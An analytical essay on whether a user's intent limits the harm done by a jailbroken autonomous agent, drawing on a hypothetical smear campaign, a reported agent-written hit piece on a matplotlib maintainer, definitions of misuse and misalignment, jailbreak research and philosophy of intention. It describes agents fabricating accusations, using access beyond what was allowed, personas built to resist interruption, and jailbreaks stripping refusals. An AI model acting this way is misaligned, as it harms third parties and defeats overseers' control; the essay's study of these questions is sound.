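# Whether user intent bounds the harm of a jailbroken autonomous agent

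## Jailbroken agents and the people who direct them

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code, accounts or money. Its developer normally trains safeguards into it, so that it refuses some harmful requests and stops when people tell it to. Users can often jailbreak an agent, which means getting around these safeguards. People disagree about whether the harm a jailbroken agent does is misuse or misalignment. Misuse is roughly harm that a user causes on purpose, and misalignment is roughly harm that comes from the system's own goals or dispositions. Much of the disagreement is about whether the user's intentions limit what the agent does.

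Suppose the owner of a small shop wants to hurt a rival across the street. The owner jailbreaks an agent, gives it a persona that accepts no interruption, and asks it to discredit the rival online. The owner also gives it 300 dollars, an email address, and accounts on a review site and two social networks, then goes back to work. The owner intends a dozen bad reviews and perhaps some gossip. A week later the agent has also published a long article full of invented accusations against the rival's bookkeeper, whom the owner had never heard of, and sent it to her other clients. Nobody in the debate denies that the owner did something wrong. They disagree about whether the article is part of what the owner chose, as the reviews are.

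### What an agent can do unattended

PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes agents as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for people. Most agents run in a loop. A language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text, receives the goal and a description of the tools it may use. It writes out a next step, such as opening a page or posting a message. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to write the next step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, the budget or time runs out, or a person intervenes.

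*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and counted a system as an agent only if it met four criteria. It had to work with little human oversight, break a high-level objective into smaller ones (the paper's example is "make money"), change its surroundings through tools instead of only conversing, and cope with under-specified instructions. The shop owner's instruction to "discredit the rival" is so under-specified that it gives no target, no method and no point at which the job is done. An agent is useful because it fills such gaps, and the bookkeeper became involved because the agent filled one of them.

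Agents also differ in how much they leave to the user. Staufer and colleagues use a five-step scale for the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Browser agents sat on the last two steps, approver and observer. With five of the 30 products, users could not easily step in between sending a request and the agent finishing. Staufer and colleagues also note that a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly, for example by posting an article that the shop owner has not read.

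It is hard to say how much work an agent can do alone. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR explains on the same page that this measures difficulty rather than how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. In May 2026 METR warned that its set of tasks gave unreliable figures above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, using new tasks that include much longer and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where the work called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon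 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by the models to be useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives another reason for caution about long tasks. It compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

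None of this protects the rival much. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its newest models turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. A smear campaign requires nothing that difficult. It consists of many short, easy pieces of work, and a bad one does the owner little harm. It is also cheap to run. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives an average of $6.72 per task on a demanding coding test, so $300 would pay for about 45 attempts at work of that size. At the listed price of $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the text of a thousand-word article costs around five cents, before any research. The agent may well lack the judgement to see that an article about a bookkeeper goes too far. The November results were weakest on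 that sort of ability, though nobody there tested anything like it.

### A case from February 2026

A real agent has already done something close to this. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is an account by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code. Shambaugh closed the submission because the maintainers want every contribution to be backed by a human who understands the code. The agent then searched for his past work and personal information, and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some made-up details.

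The user later came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, the user had assigned the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had its own accounts, a blog, and a plain-English file describing its character, which included the line "Don't stand down." The user denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and let the agent run for six more days after the post appeared.

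This account is hard to verify because the user is unidentified and there are no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the user directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent at all. The case also differs from the shop owner's. This user wished nobody any harm, if the account is true, and Shambaugh found no sign of a conventional jailbreak. The case is therefore evidence about loose instructions and a combative persona, and it doesn't show what a jailbreak would have added.

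### Developer, user and third parties

The developer trains the model and its safeguards. If it also runs the model on its own computers, it can see requests, block some of them and close accounts. The user, who may be someone running the whole agent at home, sets the goal. Another company often builds the product around the model. Staufer and colleagues write of one such product that neither the platform nor the business using it fully controls or can see what the other contributes.

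That division can leave nobody with a complete view. Rathbun's user switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent was doing. The software that ran the agent is free. The Shamblog estimates that hundreds of thousands of personal computers have a copy, and no central party can shut the agents down. Some people start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done.

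Third parties are everyone else whom the agent affects: the rival, the bookkeeper, her clients, the review site. They did not agree to the agent's actions, have no stop button, and often cannot tell what they are dealing with. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents they studied disclose what they are by default, and six agents identified themselves to websites in a way that resembles a person's browser. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident during testing at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents made up human identities and used them to manipulate people. Matias (2026), a researcher who studies behaviour online, expects both directed and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common.

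Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person with a grudge. The same worry applies to "choose" and "pursue", which Staufer and colleagues use as shorthand for computation, without implying that the system has intentions. That shorthand is enough for the shop owner's case, because whether the article went beyond what the owner intended depends on the owner's intentions and the agent's actions, not on whether the agent had intentions of its own.

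### What a jailbreak and a persona change

A language model gains knowledge and fluency from training on large amounts of text. Further training makes it skilled at tasks and gives it the default character of a polite assistant that turns down certain requests and defers to the people in charge of it. The results of all this training are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes in reply to a given text.

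A jailbreak is any input or change to the agent's set-up by which a user makes the model drop safeguards that its developer trained into it. It changes the text the model continues from, and so the model's behaviour, but not the weights. Refusals are the most obvious safeguard to be lost, though a jailbreak may remove only some of them.

An installed persona is a character, with its own attitudes and rules, that a user tells the model to adopt in place of its default one. It can change the model's tone and how far the model defers to people, meaning whether it asks before acting, accepts correction, or stops on request. Personas and jailbreaks can occur separately. A model can play a foul-mouthed pirate and still refuse to help with a burglary, and a jailbroken model can write in its usual courteous style. The shop owner has used a jailbreak to get the agent to write lies about a competitor,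 and a persona to get it to keep going.

A jailbreak leaves in place the model's knowledge and skill, and also the working habits that training rewarded, such as persistence. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it took a stranger off the list. The request was innocent, and the report mentions no jailbreak. The shop owner's agent would have the same habit and fewer refusals to check it. The owner wrote perhaps ten lines of instructions, and for everything they leave out, the agent relies on training that the owner did not design and cannot inspect.

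### Three ways to lose the safeguards

An agent can lack safeguards without having been jailbroken. Developers sometimes reduce safeguards themselves, usually to find out what a model can do without them. The people in charge have then agreed to the change, and they can contain and record the test. Containment can fail, though. Axios also reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers sometimes loosen safeguards for customers too. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. It sells Fable to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos, with different safeguards, to organisations it has vetted, which are not jailbreaking the model when they use it as agreed.

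Developers publish the weights of some models, and anyone with suitable hardware can train these models further to remove their refusals. Because this training changes the model itself, its effects last through every later conversation and carry over to every copy, whereas a jailbreak has to be part of each new session. No company can withdraw the altered model, and the extra training may also change behavior that the user did not mean to change.

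The difference affects who could have stepped in. If the shop owner jailbroke a model that a company hosts, the company might notice and close the account. If the owner retrained a model at home, no company is hosting it, so only the owner can shut it off.

### Oversight, and why someone would install resistance to it

Oversight is the ability of people to watch, correct, interrupt or shut down an agent. Much of it lies outside the model, in logs, requests for approval, spending limits and stop buttons. It is often limited to begin with. Staufer and colleagues read public documents about 30 agents but did not test the products. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but found none for four that act on their own. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

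Oversight resistance is behaviour by which an agent hinders oversight. In a mild form, the agent argues with a person who tells it to stop and carries on in the meantime. In a serious form, it conceals what it has done or works around the measures meant to halt it. A persona that calls for resistance does not guarantee it. MJ Rathbun, whose file contained "Don't stand down", published an apology within the same 59-hour stretch of activity as the attack. Shambaugh later asked the user to shut the agent down, and its account went quiet. The agent apparently did not resist the shutdown.

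People have ordinary reasons to want some resistance in an agent. An agent that keeps asking permission is tiresome, and when Rathbun reported comments on its work, the user typically replied, "you respond, dont ask me". Security is a better reason, because some strangers plant instructions in web pages hoping that agents will read and obey them, an attack called prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues list documented weaknesses to it in two of the five browser agents they surveyed. It is therefore sensible for a user to tell an agent to take no orders from people it meets online.

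The shop owner's motives are worse. The rival will complain and the review site's moderators will step in, and the owner wants the campaign to continue anyway. Perhaps the owner also expects to lose nerve and wants it to continue even then. But the instruction to "accept no interruption" covers more than the rival and the moderators. It makes no exception for the owner, who may not have thought about that when writing it.

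People explain the article on the bookkeeper in two ways. Some call it human misuse, because the owner chose to remove the safeguards, install the persona and set the goal, and everything the agent did followed from those acts. Others say the owner's choice does not settle what the agent does, because the owner left the target, the means and the stopping point open, and the model filled them in from its training.

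## How misuse and misalignment are defined

Whether the article about the bookkeeper was misuse, misalignment or both depends partly on how one defines the terms. Researchers and policy bodies have published several definitions, which differ mainly in whose intentions an agent is supposed to serve.

### Google DeepMind's definitions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's definitions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They are mainly concerned with harm on the scale of humanity, but intend the definitions to cover harm from AI in general. They sort harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a bad human differ from defences against a bad AI system. In misuse, a user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system "knowingly causes harm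 against the intent of the developer". Their other two categories are mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing it, and structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations and systems interact and no single one is at fault.

Both definitions use the developer as the standard. The user's intentions matter only to misuse, which depends on whether the user meant harm. The shop owner's fake reviews are clearly misuse. The article is harder to classify because the owner used the agent to cause harm on purpose but didn't intend this harm or mean to hurt this woman. The wording could require that the user meant the harm that actually happened or only that the user meant some harm, and the article is misuse only under the second reading.

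The definition of misalignment relies on the word "knowingly", which is hard to apply to software, so Shah and colleagues replace it with a test. An AI system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or in the process that trained it. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. Extrinsic reasons lie in surroundings that nobody told the system about, and the paper classes harm caused by them as a mistake rather than misalignment. Its example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, told to a user who happens to be at a funeral.

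Intrinsic reasons come from faulty inputs to training or from flawed "cognition" in the model, and Shah and colleagues concede that the two can be hard to separate. They illustrate both with flattery, citing an experiment in which users told a model whether they liked an argument and its assessment matched their opinion 80% of the time. People rating the model's answers during training may have rewarded agreement, which would be a faulty input. Part of the model may also infer what the user thinks and shift the answer towards it, which would be flawed cognition.

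The article looks like misalignment by this test. The agent made up the accusations, so no outside fact misled it. A probe could probably detect that the text was invented, and the developer would not endorse inventing it. If the agent had copied the accusations from a court record that confused the bookkeeper with a namesake, the reason would be extrinsic and the article would be a mistake. The agent could not have known that the owner bore the bookkeeper no ill will, but the test does not depend on the owner's wishes.

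The reviews fail the test too, because they are just as invented and the developer is just as unwilling to see them published. They are therefore both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues can accept this, since they describe their areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and expect many real cases to be mixtures, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights. But almost anything harmful that a jailbroken model writes will count as misalignment under so broad a test, so the test is poorly suited to separating the owner's contribution from the agent's. In discussing remedies, Shah and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a misuse problem and include resistance to them among the defences against bad users.

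### Whose intent is the yardstick

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) define alignment as a correspondence between an AI's goals and the goals of some group A, which they call the alignment target. A may be the designers, the users, all humans or some other group. They write about hypothetical AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task, but their definition also applies to the shop owner's agent. An agent that posts the dozen reviews is aligned if A is the owner but misaligned if A is the developer. It is also misaligned if A is everyone whose interests count morally, because that group includes the rival.

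On their account, misuse usually arises when a system pursues A's goals and gives no weight to anyone outside A. It also seems to require some alignment with the person misusing the system, because an operator who cannot steer a system cannot carry out a plan with it. That is one reason they see a tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. But they add that alignment comes in degrees, and that partial alignment might be enough for a single harmful act. For example, the shop owner's agent posted the reviews as the owner wanted, even though it was not aligned enough with the owner to leave the bookkeeper alone.

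They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system has goals that match A's current goals, whatever A comes to want later. A dynamically aligned system adjusts its goals as A's change. If the owner gives the order on Monday and regrets it on Wednesday, an agent that carries on is still aligned with the owner's goals from Monday, but only statically. An instruction to accept no interruption is in effect a request for static alignment.

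With only the user and the developer as yardsticks, there are four combinations.

| What the agent does | User's intent | Developer's intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the shop's own web page, as asked | Met | Met | Aligned with both |
| Posts a dozen fake reviews, as asked | Met | Violated | Misuse; aligned with the user, misaligned with the developer |
| Refuses to write the reviews | Violated | Met | The safeguard works; aligned with the developer, misaligned with the user |
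| Publishes the article about the bookkeeper | Violated | Violated | Misaligned with both; people dispute whether it is also misuse |

Using the table requires knowing what the owner intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists several things that intent may refer to: an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. These differ in the shop owner's case. The explicit instruction was to discredit the rival, and an article calling the rival's bookkeeper a crook arguably does so. But the owner expected reviews and gossip, and might or might not have endorsed the article.

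The same paper argues that people too easily reconstruct intentions after the event. If every unwelcome outcome counts as proof of misalignment, people can use the word to explain any failure, and nobody can test the explanation. The paper recommends setting the target beforehand. That advice is sound but hard to follow here, because the owner specified so little. The table uses the owner's expectation of a dozen reviews because it is the most definite target available.

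Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish misuse from misalignment by cause. In misuse, the user supplies a harmful objective and the AI changes what that user can accomplish. The size of that change depends on the user's ability, the AI's ability and any outside access they have. The system may do exactly as the user intends. In what they call autonomous misalignment, the system's behaviour diverges from "intended objectives or constraints". They treat these as separate mechanisms that can operate together.

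This distinction fits the shop owner's week quite well. The same agent produced the reviews by pursuing the owner's objective and the article by departing from it, so one label for the whole episode is unsatisfactory. But Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify whose constraints count. If the developer's do, the reviews also diverge from them, since the developer trained the model not to write such things, and the two mechanisms are harder to tell apart.

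### Definitions for policymakers, and two unusual ones

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence for policymakers, groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, which can overlap. It defines a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". Its box on the causes of misalignment mentions only the developers' intentions. The definition in the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also listed operators and included conflicts with people's values as well as their intentions.

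A definition that varies with context suits a survey of many fields but does little to settle a dispute. Someone who thinks the fake reviews are misalignment can choose the developer or society as the standard, and someone who disagrees can choose the user. The 2026 edition gives one example that avoids this problem. It calls an early version of a leading chatbot misaligned for threatening a user with blackmail, because nobody had intended such outputs. If misalignment means conflict with everyone's intentions, the article about the bookkeeper is an example of it, but the fake reviews are not.

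Both editions also distinguish AI systems that undermine human control because someone designed or instructed them to from systems that do so for other reasons. The 2026 edition uses "misaligned" only for systems that act against control of their own accord, which it describes as the more common concern. It lists several reasons a person might instruct a system to undermine control, including malice, a belief that less human control would be better, and emotional attachment to an AI system. The shop owner's persona, which accepts no interruption, belongs with the systems that people direct, at least while the agent resists the people the owner had in mind.

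*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what "its developers or users intended". If "or" means that divergence from either party's intent is enough, an agent that receives a malicious request is misaligned whether it complies, against its developers' intent, or refuses, against the user's.

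Some researchers don't judge an agent's actions against the user's intent. *The Shadow Self* (2026) judges them against human ethical norms, and treats misuse, malfunction and misalignment as three kinds of loss of control with different triggers. It represents a situation as a triple, s = (x, q, t), where x is the context, q the request and t the tools available to the agent. A situation counts as malicious if any part of the triple carries malicious intent. The owner's request carries such intent, so a scheme that sorts by trigger will tend to put the article with the reviews, under misuse, however far the agent strayed from the request. This makes experiments tidy, because the experimenter writes the request and knows whether it is malicious, but it settles the question about the bookkeeper by definition.

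*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) treats misuse as something the agent does. It defines "capability misuse" as an agent using a legitimate ability for an action that does not serve its task, while its objective stays the same. The example is an agent with permission to free up storage space that deletes a company's working database. If the agent had abandoned the storage problem and made destroying data its aim, the paper would call this task drift. By these definitions, the article is capability misuse if the agent was still trying to discredit the rival, and task drift if ruining the bookkeeper had become the objective. The distinction is useful, but the word "misuse" is ambiguous, because two people can agree that it describes the article while one blames the owner and the other blames the agent.

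### Whether a successful jailbreak shows misalignment

On most of these definitions, the fake reviews are misaligned with the developer in the fairly weak sense that the developer did not want them. Andréoletti (2026) makes a stronger claim in the forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave well has learned to pursue something other than what its developers intended, and that the difference shows when conditions change. Alignment by default is the optimistic view that human values are so common in the training text that a capable model will learn them without much trouble.

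Andréoletti considers only unmistakably harmful requests. A user words such a request differently from the examples in the model's safety training, and the model complies. Nobody rewarded the model for answers like this, so the training was aimed at the right behaviour. Companies have strong commercial and regulatory reasons to prevent jailbreaks, yet new ones keep appearing. The model also knows that the request is harmful, apparently even while jailbroken. Andréoletti concludes that the model probably understood the rule but learned narrower habits, which lead it to refuse in familiar cases but not reliably in others. Andréoletti calls this goal misgeneralisation, which Shah and colleagues define as learning an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to undesired behaviour in new situations.

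The argument depends mostly on the premise that the model recognizes a harmful request as harmful, and there is some evidence for this. *HARC* (2026) examines two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and finds one pattern of internal activity that accompanies harmful requests and another that accompanies refusals. In some layers the two patterns are largely separate, so one can be active without the other. The same structure appeared across five model families. *HARC* hypothesizes that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal pattern whether or not the harm pattern is present.

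*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that training models to reason at length on harmless mathematics and programming problems also made them much more likely to comply with harmful requests. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests in a standard test, while the reasoning models complied with 60% to 95%. In 20% to 60% of the cases where a reasoning model complied, depending on the model, it had reasoned its way out of refusing. In one case, about a thousand training examples were enough to produce the effect. Further tests showed that the models could still recognize which requests were harmful.

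The word "knows" is defensible if it means that the model registers the harm, which is also roughly what the intrinsic-reasons test requires. But a model can register the harm without holding a rule against helping, just as a person can recognise a forged banknote without objecting to spending it.

The usual reply to Andréoletti is that a safeguard's failure under attack shows a lack of robustness and is not evidence about the model's goals. An older forum post, *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, distinguishes clever users engineering exploits to make a model do something from a model pursuing something its operators never intended. The post compares the exploits to con artists tricking the poster's grandmother into acting against her values, which nobody would take as a sign that she is dangerous. *Eliciting bad contexts* makes the related point that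 if a model remains open to jailbreaks, some input may always produce a bad output, even when the model is in some sense not misbehaving.

Commenters under the older post raised two objections to this. One pointed out that a model which obeys a malicious user is still misaligned relative to the people who trained it. Another thought the verdict should depend on how much effort the attack takes. If the grandmother turns violent only when someone drugs her, she is a peaceful person, but someone who turns violent after a mild insult is not. This second point seems right, and it fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view that alignment comes in degrees. They say a model with no remaining jailbreaks would count as aligned, at least in that respect.

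Andréoletti rejects the robustness reply in a footnote because it doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. In the discussion below the post, one commenter observed that many jailbreaks use a false story in which helping would be right. A model that believes the story has bad judgement about people, but its values may be sound. In DeepMind's terms, the reason for the harm is then at least partly extrinsic, since the model lacked a fact about the world. Other jailbreaks involve no false belief, so this defence does not cover them. Nobody in the discussion had figures on which kind is more common.

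The same commenter objected that a language model can play many characters, so asking whether the model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. On this view, the default assistant is still aligned when a jailbreak replaces it with another character. Andréoletti replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe, but conceded that jailbreaks are only weak evidence that the default character is itself misaligned, while being strong evidence that developers have not made it dominant enough. That position is more modest and more plausible than the claim in the post's title.

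Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, explains how a model can produce harmful output without having a hidden goal. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict, and many jailbreaks work by making one norm more prominent than another. Millière argues that training gives a model shallow dispositions to respond suitably to certain kinds of request, but no real ability to weigh conflicting norms. Some reasoning models of early 2025 flagged a safety concern in their written reasoning and then produced the harmful answer anyway. On Millière's account, the disposition to help was stronger on that occasion, even though the model appears to have knowingly broken a rule. Millière answers the objection that people fall for similar tricks by arguing that people are much harder to fool because they can stop and deliberate, and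 that they can learn to deliberate better.

On this evidence, a jailbreak shows that the developer failed to give the model the intended rule in a form that holds everywhere. That is misalignment with the developer, and it is worse the easier the jailbreak was. The models in *Self-Jailbreaking* complied with plain requests, without any attack, so their failure is hard to describe as only a lack of robustness. Even so, they did what the user asked. Likewise, a jailbroken agent that writes exactly the dozen reviews its owner wanted has shown no aim beyond the owner's. The article about the bookkeeper would be better evidence of an aim beyond the owner's, because a missing refusal does not explain why the agent picked her, although the owner's loose instructions might.

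## What it means for intent to limit harm

Whether the shop owner's intent limited the harm depends on what the owner intended and what we mean by a limit. Several distinctions that philosophers have drawn about intention, mostly in debates about war and medicine, also apply to a smear campaign.

### Intending, foreseeing and being able to foresee

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes a strict sense of "intend" in which people intend only the ends they aim at and the means they choose to reach them. They foresee, but do not intend, any other effects they expect. The shop owner intends to drive away the rival's customers, as an end, and to have false reviews posted, as a means. If the owner also expects the rival's shop assistant to lose some hours of work, the owner foresees that loss without intending it.

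Foot's example of a runaway tram suggests that we can tell whether a person intends a harm or only foresees it by asking what they would do if it didn't happen. The driver steers away from five workmen and towards one, expecting to kill him. If the man survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver doesn't get down and kill him. But a judge who has decided to hang an innocent man to calm a mob has to find another way to kill him if the hanging fails. Similarly, the owner would want the reviews back up if the review site took them down, but wouldn't care if the bookkeeper's clients all ignored the article.

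Jeremy Bentham made a similar distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), using the story of Sir Walter Tyrrel, who shot King William II of England during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel wanted to kill the king, the killing was directly intentional. If he aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, it was obliquely intentional. If he never thought of killing the king, or saw no danger of it, it was unintentional.

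That last case includes both a Tyrrel who could not have known that anyone was near and a Tyrrel who never bothered to look. Most people would blame the one who didn't look. Whether a harm was foreseeable therefore depends on what a sensible person would have realised, even if the person responsible didn't foresee it. The shop owner never thought about a bookkeeper, but knew that the agent would pick its own targets and could easily have foreseen that it might pick badly.

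A person who only foresees a harm can be as guilty as one who intends it. Foot compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with gravediggers who pass on the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die, but she says morality and law would count both as murderers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a related case, adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone takes a job pumping water into a house and keeps pumping after realising the water is poisoned. The pumper poisons the household intentionally, without intending or wanting the harm. An owner who read the article on Wednesday and left the agent running would be in much the same position from then on.

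Most of these examples come from debates about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the doctrine applies only to people who pursue a good end, and only if the good is in proportion to the harm. The shop owner has no such end, so the doctrine cannot excuse the owner, and only the distinction between intending and foreseeing is useful here.

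It can be hard to say where an intention stops. Foot imagines cavers who use dynamite to blast a fat man out of the mouth of a cave, then say they meant only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Nobody would accept that excuse. Likewise, an owner who orders reviews calling a rival a cheat can't plausibly deny meaning to damage the rival's reputation. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution. But the bookkeeper is not close to the owner's aim in this way, since the reviews could fully achieve that aim without her.

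The same entry describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. Everyone disapproves of the shop owner, so people who hear the story may be too quick to conclude that the owner intended the article.

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as plans that are usually partial, with details to fill in as circumstances change. Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, uses this account to separate what people intend from what they merely foresee. "Discredit the rival" is a partial plan. Normally the person who made it would also fill in the details, and would intend each one when adding it. Here the agent filled them in, so the owner intended the plan but not the details. The owner had never heard of the bookkeeper, which makes it hard to argue that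 the owner intended whatever details came along. Bentham allows for intentions of roughly this kind, as when Tyrrel means to hit the king in the hand, the leg or both, as it may happen, but Tyrrel has both the hand and the leg in mind.

### Four things a limit could mean

The statement that a user's intent bounds the harm can mean at least four things:

- Scope: every harm the agent does is one the user intended.
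- Means: every means the agent uses is one the user would accept.
- Total: the harm adds up to no more than the user intended.
- Stopping: the user can stop the agent once it goes beyond what the user intended.

Let N be the set of harms the user intended and D the set of harms the agent did. The scope claim is that every harm in D is also in N, or D ⊆ N. If h(X) is the total severity of the harms in a set X, the total claim is h(D) ≤ h(N). Nobody has a reliable unit for h, but the notation helps show how the two claims are related. If no harm has a negative severity, the scope claim implies the total claim, because a subset's total can't exceed the whole set's. The converse is false, since an agent that forgets the reviews and sends the bookkeeper one rude email has done less harm than the owner intended, but the owner didn't intend that email.

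The implication also holds only if N lists each intended harm individually. If N contains "bad reviews" as a general category, an agent that posts 4,000 of them stays within the scope but far exceeds the intended total.

None of the four claims follows from a human having started the process. A man sets fire to a neighbour's shed, intending to destroy only the shed, but the flames reach a caravan with someone asleep inside, so the scope claim is false. The shop owner's agent posts exactly twelve reviews, but from an account whose password it stole from a pensioner. The owner would never have agreed to the theft, so the means claim is false. A woman releases a few rabbits to eat a competitor's lettuces, and two summers later rabbits have stripped every vegetable plot in the valley. The damage is all of the kind she intended, but there is far more of it than she wanted, so the total claim is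 false. A boy rolls a boulder downhill to break a fence and can't stop it when it carries on towards a house, so the stopping claim is false.

In each case the person's choice explains why the harm began, but how far it went depended on the wind, the agent, the rabbits or the slope. Supporting any of the four claims therefore requires further premises about how the agent behaves, and people who call the article misuse do offer some.

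The stopping claim is the least strict of the four because it allows some harm beyond what the user intended. The agent keeps working until the user notices the problem and acts. If it does r units of unintended harm an hour and the user takes t hours to stop it, the excess is r × t, plus any harm that continues afterwards, such as clients passing the article around. Even with a good stop button, t can reach 168 hours for a user who checks once a week.

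### The average and the worst case

The discussion so far concerns a single user. Across many users, intent can limit the harm in every case or only the average harm, and the difference is large when a few cases cause most of the harm.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 users each intend 10 units of harm. The agent causes exactly 10 units for 990 of them and 5,000 units for each of the other ten. The total is 990 × 10 + 10 × 5,000 = 59,900 units, so the mean is 59.9, about six times what each user intended. Those ten cases account for 83% of the total harm and all of the harm beyond what users intended.

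The typical user in this example would honestly report that the agent did what they wanted and no more. A researcher who followed 100 randomly chosen users would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten bad cases and concluding that intent limits harm perfectly.

The average can also hide cases where the harm far exceeds what the user intended. Suppose the agent is usually rather incompetent, so that 990 users cause only 5 units of harm each, and the other ten cause 500 each. The mean is 9.95, just under the 10 that each user intended. The total claim holds on average, although ten users each did 50 times the harm they intended. That might satisfy an insurer who covers all 1,000 users, but not the people harmed in the ten cases or anyone who wants to know whether a disaster is possible.

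### The Morris worm

In 1988 a program did far more harm than its author intended. The federal appeals court opinion in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991) describes what happened. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, to show how poor security was on the early internet. He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the worm normally left a computer alone if it already had a copy. Other programmers could have blocked the worm by making their computers falsely report that they had a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He also designed each copy to disappear when its computer shut down, which typically happened every week or two.

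Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. Copies piled up, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. He and a friend eventually sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. The FBI's retrospective, *The Morris Worm* (2018), gives an estimate of 6,000 computers hit within 24 hours, out of about 60,000 then connected. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible for Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that a commission at Cornell could not confirm that figure but was sure that thousands were hit.

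Of the four claims, only the means claim holds here. Morris himself chose every method the worm used to break in. The scope and total claims fail because he wanted copies on other people's computers but didn't want the computers to crash. The stopping claim fails because his warning arrived too late.

Yet the worm had no goals, and nobody had trained it. It applied the same few rules on every computer, so someone with a better estimate of the traffic could have predicted the result. Excess harm alone therefore does not prove misalignment, because a person's bad estimate can also cause it. Proving misalignment also requires evidence that the excess came from the system's own goals or dispositions.

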